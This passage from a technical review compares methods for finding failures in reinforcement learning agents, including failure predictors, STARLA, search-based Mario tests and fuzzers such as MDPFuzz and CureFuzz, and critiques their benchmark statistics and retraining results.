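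The reward for likely disturbances can also stop the adversary from finding any failure, because it may learn to choose only likely disturbances, under which a good agent never fails (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020). The miss distance normally counteracts this by measuring how close the adversary is to causing a failure, but some tasks have no obvious measure of closeness. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* addresses this with Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. In simulations of a car approaching a crossing pedestrian, Go-Explore found failures without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

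### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A tester can also save simulator time by predicting which test cases are worth running. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting state.

A good agent provides very few failures to learn from. One agent, trained for 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated humanoid standing, afterwards fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it for another 300,000 would produce about three falls, far too few for a network to learn a pattern.

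Earlier versions of the same agent fell much more often, and the training records show where. The team trained the predictor on those records, giving it each episode's starting state and how far the agent's training had progressed. The search then takes three steps:

1. Draw a batch of random starting states.
2. Estimate the risk of each and run the agent only from the riskiest.
3. If the agent doesn't fail, draw a new batch and repeat.

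The predictor only has to rank the starting states correctly. If it overestimates every risk tenfold, the search still picks the same one.

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two tasks. One was the humanoid, starting from different standing poses. The other was driving in TORCS, a racing simulator, on tracks of different shapes, where a failure was a collision with a wall. The median results were:

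| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time for random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Reduction in time | 27 times | 61 times |

The reduction in time is smaller because it includes training the predictor. A tester who wants many failures has to train it only once.

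The team also tried rerunning the starting states from which the agent had failed during training, most recent first. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, 11 times fewer than random testing, and required no predictor. But an agent can learn to handle the exact cases it trained on and still fail in similar ones. For one humanoid agent, none of the old failures recurred.

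The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If training removes every early weakness and introduces a new one, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places. The method also needs the training records, which a tester who downloads a finished agent may not have.

These savings would be far smaller for an agent that fails often. Random testing of Roach finds a failure about once every 14 episodes, so even a perfect predictor couldn't find the first one more than about 14 times faster. The experiments also measure only the time to one failure, and a search that always picks the riskiest start may keep finding the same fault.

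Uesato and colleagues' predictor covers only starting states. A tester could extend it by adding disturbances to its input, such as the strength and timing of a gust, provided similar disturbances occurred in the agent's training.

### STARLA: recombining episodes

STARLA, from Zolfagharian and colleagues, predicts failures from whole episodes. It uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most promising candidates in a population over many generations. Each candidate is an episode written as a list of states and actions.

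The first population comes from running the agent at random. STARLA then favours episodes on three measures:

- **Low total reward.**
- **A high predicted chance of failure.** The prediction comes from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.
- **An uncertain agent.** STARLA measures how much more probable the agent's chosen action was than its second choice.

Zolfagharian and colleagues use several measures because reward alone can be misleading. A car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn more reward. The uncertainty measure helps because a small change to the situation may change an uncertain agent's action.

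STARLA makes a new episode by cutting one episode at a random point, finding another that contains a similar state, and joining the start of one to the end of the other. In the street example, it might join a drive with a fast approach to one in which a neighbouring car cuts in. It also makes small changes to single steps.

STARLA compares states by the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the reward that will follow each action. It divides these values into ranges and groups two states together, treating them as the same, if each action's value falls in the same range in both. With ranges five points wide, a state with Q-values of 83 for braking and 61 for holding speed would match one with 82 and 64. The random forest also uses these groups, taking as input a list of the ones an episode contains.

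This matching can again produce impossible histories. Two street scenes can have the same Q-values even though the other cars are in different places, so cars may suddenly jump at the point where two episodes are joined. Zolfagharian and colleagues define a valid episode as one in which the agent can reach every state from the start. A tester therefore has to run a joined episode in the simulator before counting it as a failure.

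The random forest learns from the agent's training episodes as well as from random runs. Later training episodes are more likely to be chosen because they are closer to how the finished agent behaves. In a record of 1,000 episodes, the last is 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as the first.

STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes on agents trained for Cart Pole and MountainCar. These are small tasks with a few possible actions. The published method requires a fixed set of actions and the agent's Q-value for each one. Roach outputs continuous steering and doesn't calculate a value for each action, so STARLA couldn't test it without changes.

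### Letting a search solve the task first

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues look for dangerous moments without using the agent. A simple search program first attempts the task, and the places where it runs into trouble become the tests. The team applied this method to agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.

The program uses depth-first search. It tries one action after another until the character dies, then goes back a step and tries a different action. If every action from there also leads to death, it goes back further. It stops when it reaches the goal, having found one successful route through the level.

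Some points on this route are boundary states, where the program found a way to continue but at least one other action led to certain death. An example would be the last spot from which the character can still jump over a pit.

When the game is partly random, the program has to repeat each action to see its possible results. To have probability $c$ of seeing a result that occurs with probability $p$, it needs

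$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repeats. With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, this comes to 22. The calculation covers one rare result at a time. If a level contains 20 such results, the program will miss two of them on average.

The tester replays the successful route up to a boundary state and then lets the agent take over. The agent fails if it dies within the next 40 steps. Every test runs ten times. A second set of tests gives the agent control slightly before or after each boundary state, and a third forces different combinations of actions just before the handover.

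The method largely avoids unfair test cases. The replayed actions follow the game's rules, so the events before the handover are possible, and the program has already found a way to succeed from that point. The third set of tests is more likely to be unfair, because a forced action may leave the character in a position it can't recover from.

All the agents failed some tests. The agent with the most actions to choose from died in about 38% of the basic tests, and the one that could only run and jump to the right died in 10%. Handing over control near the boundary states exposed failures that the basic tests had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster.

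These percentages measure how well an agent escapes from dangerous situations, but not how often it gets into them. A cautious agent might never approach a pit at the speed used in the replay. Tappler and colleagues argue that a safe agent should cope with whatever situation it faces. That standard is reasonable when another driver can force a car into danger, but less so when only the agent's own actions could create the situation.

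Agents that earned higher rewards generally died less often, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and deaths across agents, stages of training and sets of tests. But among the agents with little training, the safest earned the lowest reward.

The team also used fuzzing to test performance. A genetic algorithm altered the successful route over 50 generations, favouring versions that visited new parts of the level and still earned high rewards. The tester then started the agent from points along these routes and compared its reward with the route's, which serves as a benchmark when the best possible score is unknown. At first, only the well-trained agent with the fewest actions beat this benchmark.

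Depth-first search would be much harder to use in CARLA, because the program needs to return to earlier moments repeatedly and the traffic has to behave the same way each time. With 15 combinations of steering and pedals and 22 repeats of each, exploring a single decision would take 330 runs.

### Fuzzers for whole driving systems

Other fuzzers test complete driving systems in CARLA. DriveFuzz, for example, changes the traffic and weather around software whose separate modules detect objects, locate the car, plan a path and control the steering and pedals. *Gimitest* describes a related program, DeepCollision, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to change the surroundings during a test. Neither program requires the driving software under test to be a trained agent.

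The bug counts from these studies are not comparable with the failure counts for a single agent. If a fuzzer for a modular system finds 300 collisions and the developers trace them to three mistakes in the code, they would report three bugs. A study of a learned agent would normally report 300 failures, because no one could trace them to specific lines of code.

A modular system can also go wrong in more ways than Roach. A camera module may miss a lorry, or the planner may receive a correct warning too late to act on it. Neither can happen to Roach, because it drives from the simulator's map. Finding many bugs in a modular system therefore doesn't show that it drives worse than Roach, or that its fuzzer is better than the one used on Roach.

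### What Gimitest provides

*Gimitest* presents an open-source Python tool that makes many of these tests easier to write. Its main feature is that testers can insert code before and after every step of an episode and every reset. The tool works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two widely used collections of simulated tasks, and supports tasks with one agent or several.

To simulate a gust, the tester adds code that applies a force just before a step. To simulate a sensor dropout, the code runs after the step and gives the agent its previous observation again. Gimitest runs the tester's checks on the outcome before any such changes, so the oracle uses the actual outcome while the agent receives the faulty reading. Gimitest can also record every state, action and reward for later analysis.

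In one demonstration, an attacker used the network's gradients to alter what a MountainCar agent observed after every action. Most of the successful attacks came near the start or as the car was building up speed to leave the valley.

*Gimitest* argues that such attacks and random noise expose the same kind of weakness. However, random noise rarely produces the errors an attack needs. If an attack has to shift each of the ten numbers in an observation in a particular direction, random errors will match all ten directions only once in 1,024 steps on average, and matching them for several steps in a row is far less likely. A tester who wants to know how the agent handles faulty sensors should therefore draw errors from a realistic model, as in adaptive stress testing.

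Gimitest doesn't select disturbances or check that they are realistic, so the tester has to supply both the search method and the limits. It can't yet run tests in parallel. Its developers haven't yet studied its use with separate simulators such as CARLA, where parallel runs would help most.

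## How the methods compare under the same conditions

Most of the fuzzers described so far did well in their own developers' experiments, but they were tested on different agents, with different time limits, and were compared against different methods. Kang and colleagues, who developed none of the methods, ran random testing and five of the fuzzers on the same agents and server: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, the generative method G-Model, and QDFuzz (their name for quality diversity testing). They left out AgentFuzz and the Super Mario search because the code was unavailable or the results were too hard to reproduce.

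Each method had 12 hours per run and five runs per task, with the settings its developers recommended. The tasks differed a lot in size:

| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's failure rate in 1,000 random cases | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Seeds at the start | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Numbers the fuzzer can change | 1 | 15 | 63 |

The team chose agents with low failure rates because an agent that fails constantly makes every fuzzer look good.

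### Results in CARLA

The failures below are unique crashes that passed the check with a second agent. The spread is the standard deviation across the five runs, as a percentage of the average.

| Method | Test cases | Failures | Spread | Share that failed | Input diversity | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 55% | 15.2% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 68% | 9.0% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
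| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 9% | 7.9% | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 5% | 6.6% | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 42% | 6.3% | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 67% | 3.8% | 10.0 | 8.4 |

A method can find more failures by running more test cases or by choosing test cases that are more likely to fail. MDPFuzz ran 20% fewer test cases than random testing, but each was 2.3 times as likely to fail, so it found 85% more failures. Kang and colleagues credit MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. It was much faster than CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz in the two simpler tasks, but random testing ran more test cases than MDPFuzz in all three tasks, so speed can't explain MDPFuzz's lead over random testing.

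The simulator takes up most of the running time in CARLA, so the methods rank in the same order by failures per test case as by total failures.

### Why random testing came second in the simpler tasks

Speed mattered far more in BipedalWalker:

| Method | Test cases | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3% |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8% |
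| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6% |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0% |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3% |

QDFuzz had the highest failure rate per test case, 3.1 times that of random testing, but random testing ran 3.4 times as many test cases and found slightly more failures. SeqDivFuzz was slow and also chose its test cases poorly. At its own failure rate, it would have found only about 5,900 failures even if it had run as many test cases as random testing.

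The choice of budget also explains an apparent conflict with the 2024 quality diversity study by Mazouni and colleagues. They gave every method 5,000 test cases, and in BipedalWalker, MAP-Elites beat MDPFuzz, which beat random testing. Ranking the methods by failures per test case in Kang and colleagues' results gives the same order. MDPFuzz beats QDFuzz only when both run for the same number of hours.

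The results were closer in MountainCar, where MDPFuzz found 5,861 failures, random testing 5,731 and QDFuzz 5,455, while the other three methods found between 1,045 and 1,210. The fuzzers change only the car's starting position, and nearly identical positions count as separate failures, so a count of several thousand mostly reflects how many positions a method tested in the time available.

Kang and colleagues say random testing succeeded in these two tasks because the tasks have few dimensions, which makes failures easy to find without guidance. They add that it becomes less effective in large search spaces. However, random testing finds failures at the rate the agent fails on random test cases, regardless of how many numbers describe each case. It found failures at a higher rate in CARLA (6.6%) than in the simpler tasks (0.9% and 1.8%). A simpler explanation for its lower rank in CARLA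 is that it lost its speed advantage.

### The case for a random baseline

Random testing found more failures than the fuzzer in ten of 15 comparisons, which covered five fuzzers in three tasks each. In six of those ten, the random test cases were also more likely to fail, so a faster computer wouldn't have put the fuzzer ahead.

In their main experiments, Pang and colleagues and He and colleagues compared fuzzers only with each other, which can't show whether fuzzers find more failures than random testing. In He and colleagues' paper, CureFuzz found 658 failures in BipedalWalker and MDPFuzz found 126. Kang and colleagues' random tester found about 670 an hour with the same type of agent. The two studies used different computers and software, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows how little a failure count means without a baseline.

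Random testing is also easy to set up. It needs no seed pool, scaling factors or neural networks, so less can go wrong in the code. Its CARLA totals varied by 5% between runs, the lowest spread of any method.

These results apply to agents that fail fairly often. If the two-legged walker failed once in 100,000 episodes, random testing would find only four or five failures in 12 hours, and a method that chose its test cases well would have much more room to improve on that.

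### How much of the ranking could be chance

MDPFuzz's CARLA average of 291 has a standard deviation of about 160. A run one standard deviation below the average would find 131 failures, fewer than random testing's average of 157. The published spreads allow a rough estimate of how uncertain MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is, if the totals from different runs follow a bell curve:

| Task | Average lead | 95% confidence interval |
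|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 130 | −70 to 330 |
| BipedalWalker | 3,919 | 2,600 to 5,300 |
| CARLA | 134 | −65 to 330 |

Only the lead in BipedalWalker is clear. In CARLA, G-Model's lead over random testing is better supported than MDPFuzz's. G-Model found only 31 more failures than random testing, but its runs were much more consistent, and the interval for that difference is about 9 to 53.

Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz found significantly more failures than every other method. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs by size. With five pairs, the usual two-sided version cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, which is above their threshold of 0.05. They presumably pooled the runs from all three tasks, since they give each method a single grade covering all of them. Pooling gives the most weight to BipedalWalker, where the differences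 are in the thousands, and shows little about CARLA on its own.

MDPFuzz's totals may vary so much because it keeps returning to seeds where a small change has a large effect on the reward. A run that finds a productive seed early can therefore collect many similar failures. Kang and colleagues warn that this kind of guidance can keep the search stuck in one area.

The number of CARLA test cases also varied by 33% between runs for MDPFuzz, but by less than 4% for every other method. The paper does not explain why. One run may have stopped early: four runs of about 2,190 test cases and one of about 780 would produce these figures, though other combinations would also fit. If a run did stop early, MDPFuzz's average may be too low.

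The BipedalWalker results contain a further inconsistency. In the retraining part of the study, the 12-hour totals before retraining are 8,952 for MDPFuzz, 4,399 for random testing and 2,418 for QDFuzz. The methods rank in the same order as in the main comparison, but random testing's total is 45% lower, even though it varied by less than 1% between runs there. The two experiments must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

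### What the diversity scores measure

To estimate how many kinds of failure each method found, Kang and colleagues sorted the failures into clusters. Input diversity is the number of clusters among the starting conditions, and output diversity is the number among the trajectories. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which for each failure is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

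where $a$ is its average distance to the other failures in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the clusters are compact and well separated.

With only one cluster there is no "nearest other cluster", so $b$ and the coefficient are undefined. A method that picks the number of clusters this way can't normally return fewer than two. The published scores fit this, since 20 of the 36 averages are exactly 2.0 with no variation between runs, and none is lower.

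A fuzzer can therefore score 2.0 even if it found only one kind of failure, or many kinds that blend into each other without clear gaps. The team also required a 20% improvement in the coefficient when choosing the number of clusters. If this means that each extra cluster has to bring that improvement, a rise from 0.50 with two clusters to 0.58 with three would be too small, and the score would stay at 2.

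A method can search widely and still score low on input diversity. Random testing draws starting conditions from the whole permitted range, yet it scored 2.0 in all three tasks, probably because evenly scattered points don't form clusters. A fuzzer that makes small changes to a few productive seeds produces a tight group of failures around each one, and the clustering can easily separate these groups. CureFuzz's score of 12 in CARLA might mean that it found failures around a dozen seeds, without necessarily searching more widely than random testing.

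Output diversity is more useful because it compares what the agent did. Kang and colleagues examined four falls in BipedalWalker, two from each of two clusters. In the first pair the robot lost its support at low speed and fell forwards, while in the second it tipped back, failed to recover and fell backwards. These are different faults, although four examples can't show that every cluster is equally meaningful.

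MDPFuzz scored the minimum for output diversity in CARLA, while random testing found about half as many failures but scored 6.2. This supports the team's view that MDPFuzz's failures there were very similar. This was not the case in BipedalWalker, where MDPFuzz scored 13.0, close to random testing's 15.8 and QDFuzz's 16.4.

The paper's claims about SeqDivFuzz are less reliable. One passage says it has the highest output diversity in BipedalWalker, with a score of 8, but the table lists 8.0 as its input diversity and 2.0, the minimum, as its output diversity. The abstract also describes SeqDivFuzz as excelling at finding diverse behaviours, but the team's significance tests place it in the lower group for output diversity, with MDPFuzz and CureFuzz. QDFuzz, G-Model and random testing form the higher group. The methods did not differ significantly in input diversity.

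### Finding failures early

The total after 12 hours doesn't show when a method found its failures, which matters to a tester with less time. Kang and colleagues therefore plotted the running total against time and measured the area under the curve. A method that found failures at a steady rate and ended with 157 would score $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 12 \times 157 = 942$. Random testing in CARLA scored close to this, at 937.

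MDPFuzz had the highest score in all three tasks. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz scored 54,275 and random testing 48,439, even though random testing found more failures overall. QDFuzz must have found more of its failures early and then slowed down, so it would probably have found more failures than random testing in a shorter run.

The scores for CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz look too low. According to the paper, both ran out of seeds within four hours in MountainCar and eight hours in BipedalWalker. If CureFuzz had found its 1,000 BipedalWalker failures by the eighth hour, the remaining four hours alone should add 4,000 to its score. Its published score is 1,474, which is possible only if the team stopped measuring when the fuzzer stopped. This partly explains the reported 600-fold gap between MDPFuzz and SeqDivFuzz in BipedalWalker.

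The team's second measure of efficiency is the average number of mutations behind each failure. In MountainCar it is about one for MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. But MDPFuzz ran 76 test cases for every failure it found (a 1.3% failure rate), so the measure must count only the mutations that led from a seed to the failure. G-Model ran 204 test cases per failure, 2.7 times as many as MDPFuzz, a much smaller difference than in the mutation counts.

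### Which version of MDPFuzz won

Kang and colleagues ran an "updated version" of MDPFuzz, but their paper doesn't say whether coverage guidance was on or off. The software from the 2024 replication can run either way, according to its PyPI download page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*.

The speed of MDPFuzz in Kang and colleagues' experiments suggests that coverage guidance was off. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's implementation, coverage guidance more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA, so a fuzzer using it should run fewer than half as many test cases in the same time. Kang and colleagues' MDPFuzz ran 71% as many test cases as random testing in MountainCar and 81% as many in BipedalWalker. The extra episodes needed to estimate sensitivity could account for this gap.

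The original code would have been far too slow. In BipedalWalker, He and colleagues measured almost a second of overhead per test case, so 359,301 test cases would need 97 hours for overhead alone. Kang and colleagues also describe MDPFuzz's guidance as lightweight and driven by sensitivity, which better fits the version without coverage. This doesn't prove that coverage guidance was off, but their released code should show whether it was.

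If coverage guidance was off, the winning method chose test cases using only sensitivity and reward. That would agree with the replication, in which the simpler fuzzer also did better. If coverage guidance was on, Kang and colleagues' results would be the best evidence so far that it can work, although they would still need to be compared with results from the same method without it.

### Why CureFuzz won in one study and lost in the other

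He and colleagues, who developed CureFuzz, found that it beat both MDPFuzz and G-Model in CARLA and BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues found the opposite order in both tasks:

| | He and colleagues, CARLA | Kang and colleagues, CARLA | He and colleagues, BipedalWalker | Kang and colleagues, BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CureFuzz | 295 | 140 | 658 | 1,000 |
| G-Model | 158 | 188 | 281 | 1,050 |
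| MDPFuzz | 120 | 291 | 126 | 11,945 |

In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found more failures in Kang and colleagues' study than in the original CureFuzz study, but MDPFuzz found 95 times as many. Both studies used the same kind of agent, trained with the same algorithm, so a difference in agents is unlikely to explain the change.

Most of the increase in failures found by MDPFuzz came from speed. Kang and colleagues' version ran 54 times as many test cases in 12 hours as Pang and colleagues' original, and each test case was 1.8 times as likely to fail. Changes to the computers, software and simulator settings may have contributed to these differences, along with the updated code.

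CureFuzz's code may also have had bugs. The code for He and colleagues' paper, soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, is built on the original MDPFuzz code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found bugs. CureFuzz reuses MDPFuzz's mutation code, so in BipedalWalker both fuzzers may have wasted about a fifth of their mutations repeating the same test. That would have lowered both totals without favouring either.

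Early stopping probably reduced the number of failures CureFuzz found in BipedalWalker, but not enough to change its rank much. If it had used up its seeds after eight hours and could have continued at the same rate, it would have found about 1,500. It found exactly 1,000 in each of the five runs, the same as the number of starting seeds, which suggests that the code removed each seed once it had produced a failure. The published algorithm contains no such rule, so the version Kang and colleagues ran may not match it. The same limit can't have applied in CARLA, where CureFuzz found 140 failures from 100 starting seeds.

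The conflict over CARLA has more possible causes:

- **The agent.** He and colleagues' agent drove from camera images, not from a map like Roach.
- **The definition of failure.** Only Kang and colleagues counted cars that didn't arrive in time.
- **The validity check.** Only Kang and colleagues used a second agent. This could hurt CureFuzz, which looks for unfamiliar situations that may be hard for both agents, but the paper doesn't report how many failures the check removed for each method.
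- **The settings.** The scaling factors recommended for CureFuzz may not suit the size of Roach's rewards.

Neither study varied these one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most. The CARLA result is also less certain in the later study. He and colleagues' 95% margins are ±38 failures for CureFuzz and ±23 for MDPFuzz, far smaller than the gap between the two methods. In Kang and colleagues' runs, MDPFuzz found 151 more failures on average, but both methods' results varied so much that chance could explain the difference.

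The result from He and colleagues may therefore be correct for their agent and the version of MDPFuzz available to them, but it doesn't show that measuring novelty finds more failures in general. Kang and colleagues' study is better evidence on that question because the team had no method of its own to promote and included random testing. However, it is a single study with one agent per task.

### Whether to run more than one fuzzer

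Kang and colleagues recommend combining methods, because the failing seeds from different methods barely overlapped in any of the three tasks.

How much this result shows depends on what the paper counted as a seed. Elsewhere, the paper uses "initial seed" to mean the starting state of a failing episode. If those states were compared, almost no overlap is expected, because even two runs of random testing, which search the same region in the same way, would rarely pick exactly the same starting state.

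The overlap between the fuzzers' failures would be more informative if the comparison used the seeds that every method started from, especially in CARLA, where there were only 100. But that interpretation is hard to reconcile with CureFuzz's 1,000 failures in BipedalWalker. If CureFuzz found one failure from each of the 1,000 seeds, every seed that failed for another fuzzer would also have failed for CureFuzz. Comparing two runs of the same fuzzer would help, because low overlap between them couldn't come from a difference in method.

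Mazouni and Gotlieb compared the methods more directly by mapping the failures each one found. In four of their seven tasks, including BipedalWalker, random testing and both versions of MDPFuzz found failures in much the same areas. In ACAS Xu, each method seemed to find some failures that the others missed. In CARLA, random testing's failures were spread more widely than the fuzzers', so combining methods looks more useful there than in BipedalWalker.

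The output diversity scores support the same conclusion. If a tester split 12 hours in CARLA equally between MDPFuzz and G-Model, the two would find about 240 failures at their average rates. That is 51 fewer than MDPFuzz would find alone, but the failures would probably be of more kinds. Kang and colleagues suggest pairing MDPFuzz with QDFuzz, but in CARLA G-Model had a higher output diversity score than QDFuzz and far more consistent results. Kang and colleagues didn't test any combination, so the best pairing is still unknown.

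Running random testing alongside MDPFuzz would also make sense in CARLA. Random testing found more varied behaviour than MDPFuzz, and a tester who wants a failure rate has to run random episodes anyway.

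## Using the failures to retrain agents and to warn of danger

Developers can use a trained agent's failures to retrain it, since they can't fix it by correcting a line of code. They can also use the failures to train a monitor, a second program that watches the agent and raises an alarm when it seems about to fail. Kang and colleagues tried both on BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot. They left out MountainCar, which they judged too simple to give a meaningful result, and CARLA, which would have needed more than a month of training.

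### Early repairs to the aircraft system

The MDPFuzz and CureFuzz papers both reported successful repairs to the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The repair was straightforward because these networks learned from labelled examples. People studied the collisions, labelled each one with the advisory that would have avoided it, and trained the networks further on the corrected examples.

MDPFuzz's developers retrained the agent on a mix of these examples and ordinary encounters, then ran MDPFuzz again for 12 hours. It found 29 collisions, 79% fewer than the 139 found before retraining. When He and colleagues followed the same procedure with the collisions from one CureFuzz run, a second run found 55 collisions of four kinds, 73% fewer than the first.

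Each team measured its repair with the fuzzer that had supplied the training failures, so neither result shows whether a different search would also have found fewer collisions. In the MDPFuzz study, the agent's average reward on 3,000 random encounters was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after. This makes a general loss of performance unlikely, but it is weak evidence about rare collisions, because 3,000 encounters would include only two or three even at the rate MDPFuzz originally achieved, 0.08% of test cases.

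Hand-labelling also doesn't extend easily to a reinforcement learning agent. A person can choose between five advisories but can't specify the right force for every joint of a stumbling robot many times a second.

### Replaying failures more often

Kang and colleagues avoid labelling by using the agent's replay buffer, the store of past experience that its training algorithm learns from. Each entry, called a transition, records one step of an episode: typically the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. Their recipe has five steps:

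1. Run a fuzzer for 12 hours and save the failures.
2. Fill the buffer with 10,000 transitions from failing episodes and 90,000 from the agent's original training.
3. Give each failing transition a sampling weight of 10 and each ordinary one a weight of 1.
4. Update the agent's network 50,000 times from the buffer, without running any new episodes.
5. Run a fuzzer on the retrained agent for another 12 hours, starting from the same seeds.

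The weights determine how often the agent sees its failures. The share of draws that come from failing episodes is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10}{10{,}000 \times 10 + 90{,}000 \times 1} \approx 53\%,$$

although these transitions fill only 10% of the buffer. The ordinary transitions are there to stop the agent from forgetting how to walk.

The buffer holds 10,000 transitions for every fuzzer, so a method that finds thousands of failures supplies no more training data than one that finds a hundred. If a typical fall takes 100 steps, the buffer has room for about 100 failing episodes, which is enough for all 85 of SeqDivFuzz's failures but only about 1% of MDPFuzz's 8,952.

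A failing transition records an action that came before a fall, but not one that would have prevented it. Training lowers the agent's estimate of that action's value, so the agent moves towards actions it now rates more highly. It runs no new episodes during retraining, so it can't test whether those actions are any better.

### Why the same fuzzer is a poor judge

To test the retrained agents more fairly, Kang and colleagues ran all six methods on each of them. The table shows how the number of failures changed, so a minus sign is an improvement:

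| Source of the training failures | Tested with the same method | Tested with random testing | Tested with MDPFuzz | Tested with QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% |
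| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% |

After the agent was retrained on QDFuzz's failures, MDPFuzz found 30.7% more failures in it than before, and random testing found 15.1% more. Its failure rate on a separate set of 1,000 random cases rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. However, when each retrained agent was tested with the same method that had supplied its failures, none got worse, and QDFuzz clearly gave the best result.

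Retraining can replace an agent's old failures with new ones. Suppose a driving agent brakes too late for cars that cut in, and retraining teaches it to brake hard whenever a car comes close. A fuzzer that had found mostly late braking would now report a large improvement, but another might find that the agent keeps stopping beside parked vans and never reaches its destination.

The last column of the table gives another reason to doubt the 41.5% drop. QDFuzz found at least 51% fewer failures in four agents trained on other methods' failures, a larger drop than in the agent trained on its own. Yet random testing found 47.8% more failures in one of those four, the CureFuzz agent. The 41.5% therefore seems to reflect how QDFuzz behaves as a tester more than the value of its failures as training data.

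Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced the number of failures that all six methods found, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. (The paper's text gives the lower figure as 17.5%, but four of the six results in its table are below that.) The 2.0% is a drop in CureFuzz's count from 804 to 788. CureFuzz found between 785 and 804 failures in every retrained agent, so retraining barely affects its count. SeqDivFuzz's own count fell from 85 to 75, which could easily be chance. The best evidence that retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures helps is the 17.5% drop in random testing's count, because that count is in the thousands and random testing doesn't adapt to the agent.

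Kang and colleagues suggest that SeqDivFuzz's failures transfer well because it removes near-copies. They attribute CureFuzz's poor result to failures that are too far from normal situations, and advise developers to filter out extreme cases before retraining. No experiment has tested either explanation yet. A simple test of the second would be to retrain on CureFuzz's failures with and without the most unusual ones.

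### Failures that retraining adds

A regression fault is a case that the agent handled before retraining but fails afterwards. Such faults are hard to avoid in a neural network because the same weights affect many situations, so an update that prevents a robot from falling in one situation can upset its balance in another.

The 1,000 random cases make it possible to count them. The original agent failed in 16. From the failure and regression rates that Kang and colleagues published, the retrained agents compare as follows:

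| Source of the training failures | Old failures fixed | New failures | Total failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| G-Model | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| QDFuzz | 12 | 15 | 19 |

After retraining, SeqDivFuzz's failure rate was still 1.6%, but 14 of the 16 failures were new, so the rate alone does not show the effect of retraining.

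These numbers are too small to rank the methods. Even for random testing, the most lopsided result, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about one time in ten if retraining were equally likely to break a case or fix one. Some cases may also have switched for reasons unrelated to retraining. If the simulation has any uncontrolled randomness, the original agent would fail in a slightly different set of cases each time. Running that agent twice on the same 1,000 cases would show how many switch without retraining.

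The results from the random cases also conflict with those from the 12-hour tests. The agent retrained on failures from random testing failed in 26 of the 1,000 cases, up from 16, yet random testing found 8.1% fewer failures in it over 12 hours. The agent retrained on G-Model's failures failed in 13 of the random cases, down from 16, but had 27.6% more failures over 12 hours. The 12-hour tests include far more failures, so chance affects their results less, but their totals also depend on how many episodes fit into the time.

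Developers of ordinary software keep their old tests and rerun them after every change. Developers of agents can do the same by saving the cases an agent passed as well as those it failed, and rejecting a retrained agent that fails too many of them. If they compare several retrained agents this way, they need to run a final check on the one that does best, using new random cases, because it may have been lucky on the saved ones.

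### Practising from difficult starting points

In their 2025 workshop paper, Eniser and colleagues start some training episodes from states where testing has found a weakness, so the agent can discover a better response by trial and error, which replaying old transitions doesn't allow. They identify these states by comparing the agent's reward in a situation with its reward in a harder version of it.

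Before training, a fuzzer creates a pool of 500 or 1,000 such pairs. The training program tests the agent on the pool 50 times during training and adds any weak states to a collection. A state that is weak in several of these tests enters the collection several times, which makes the program more likely to pick it.

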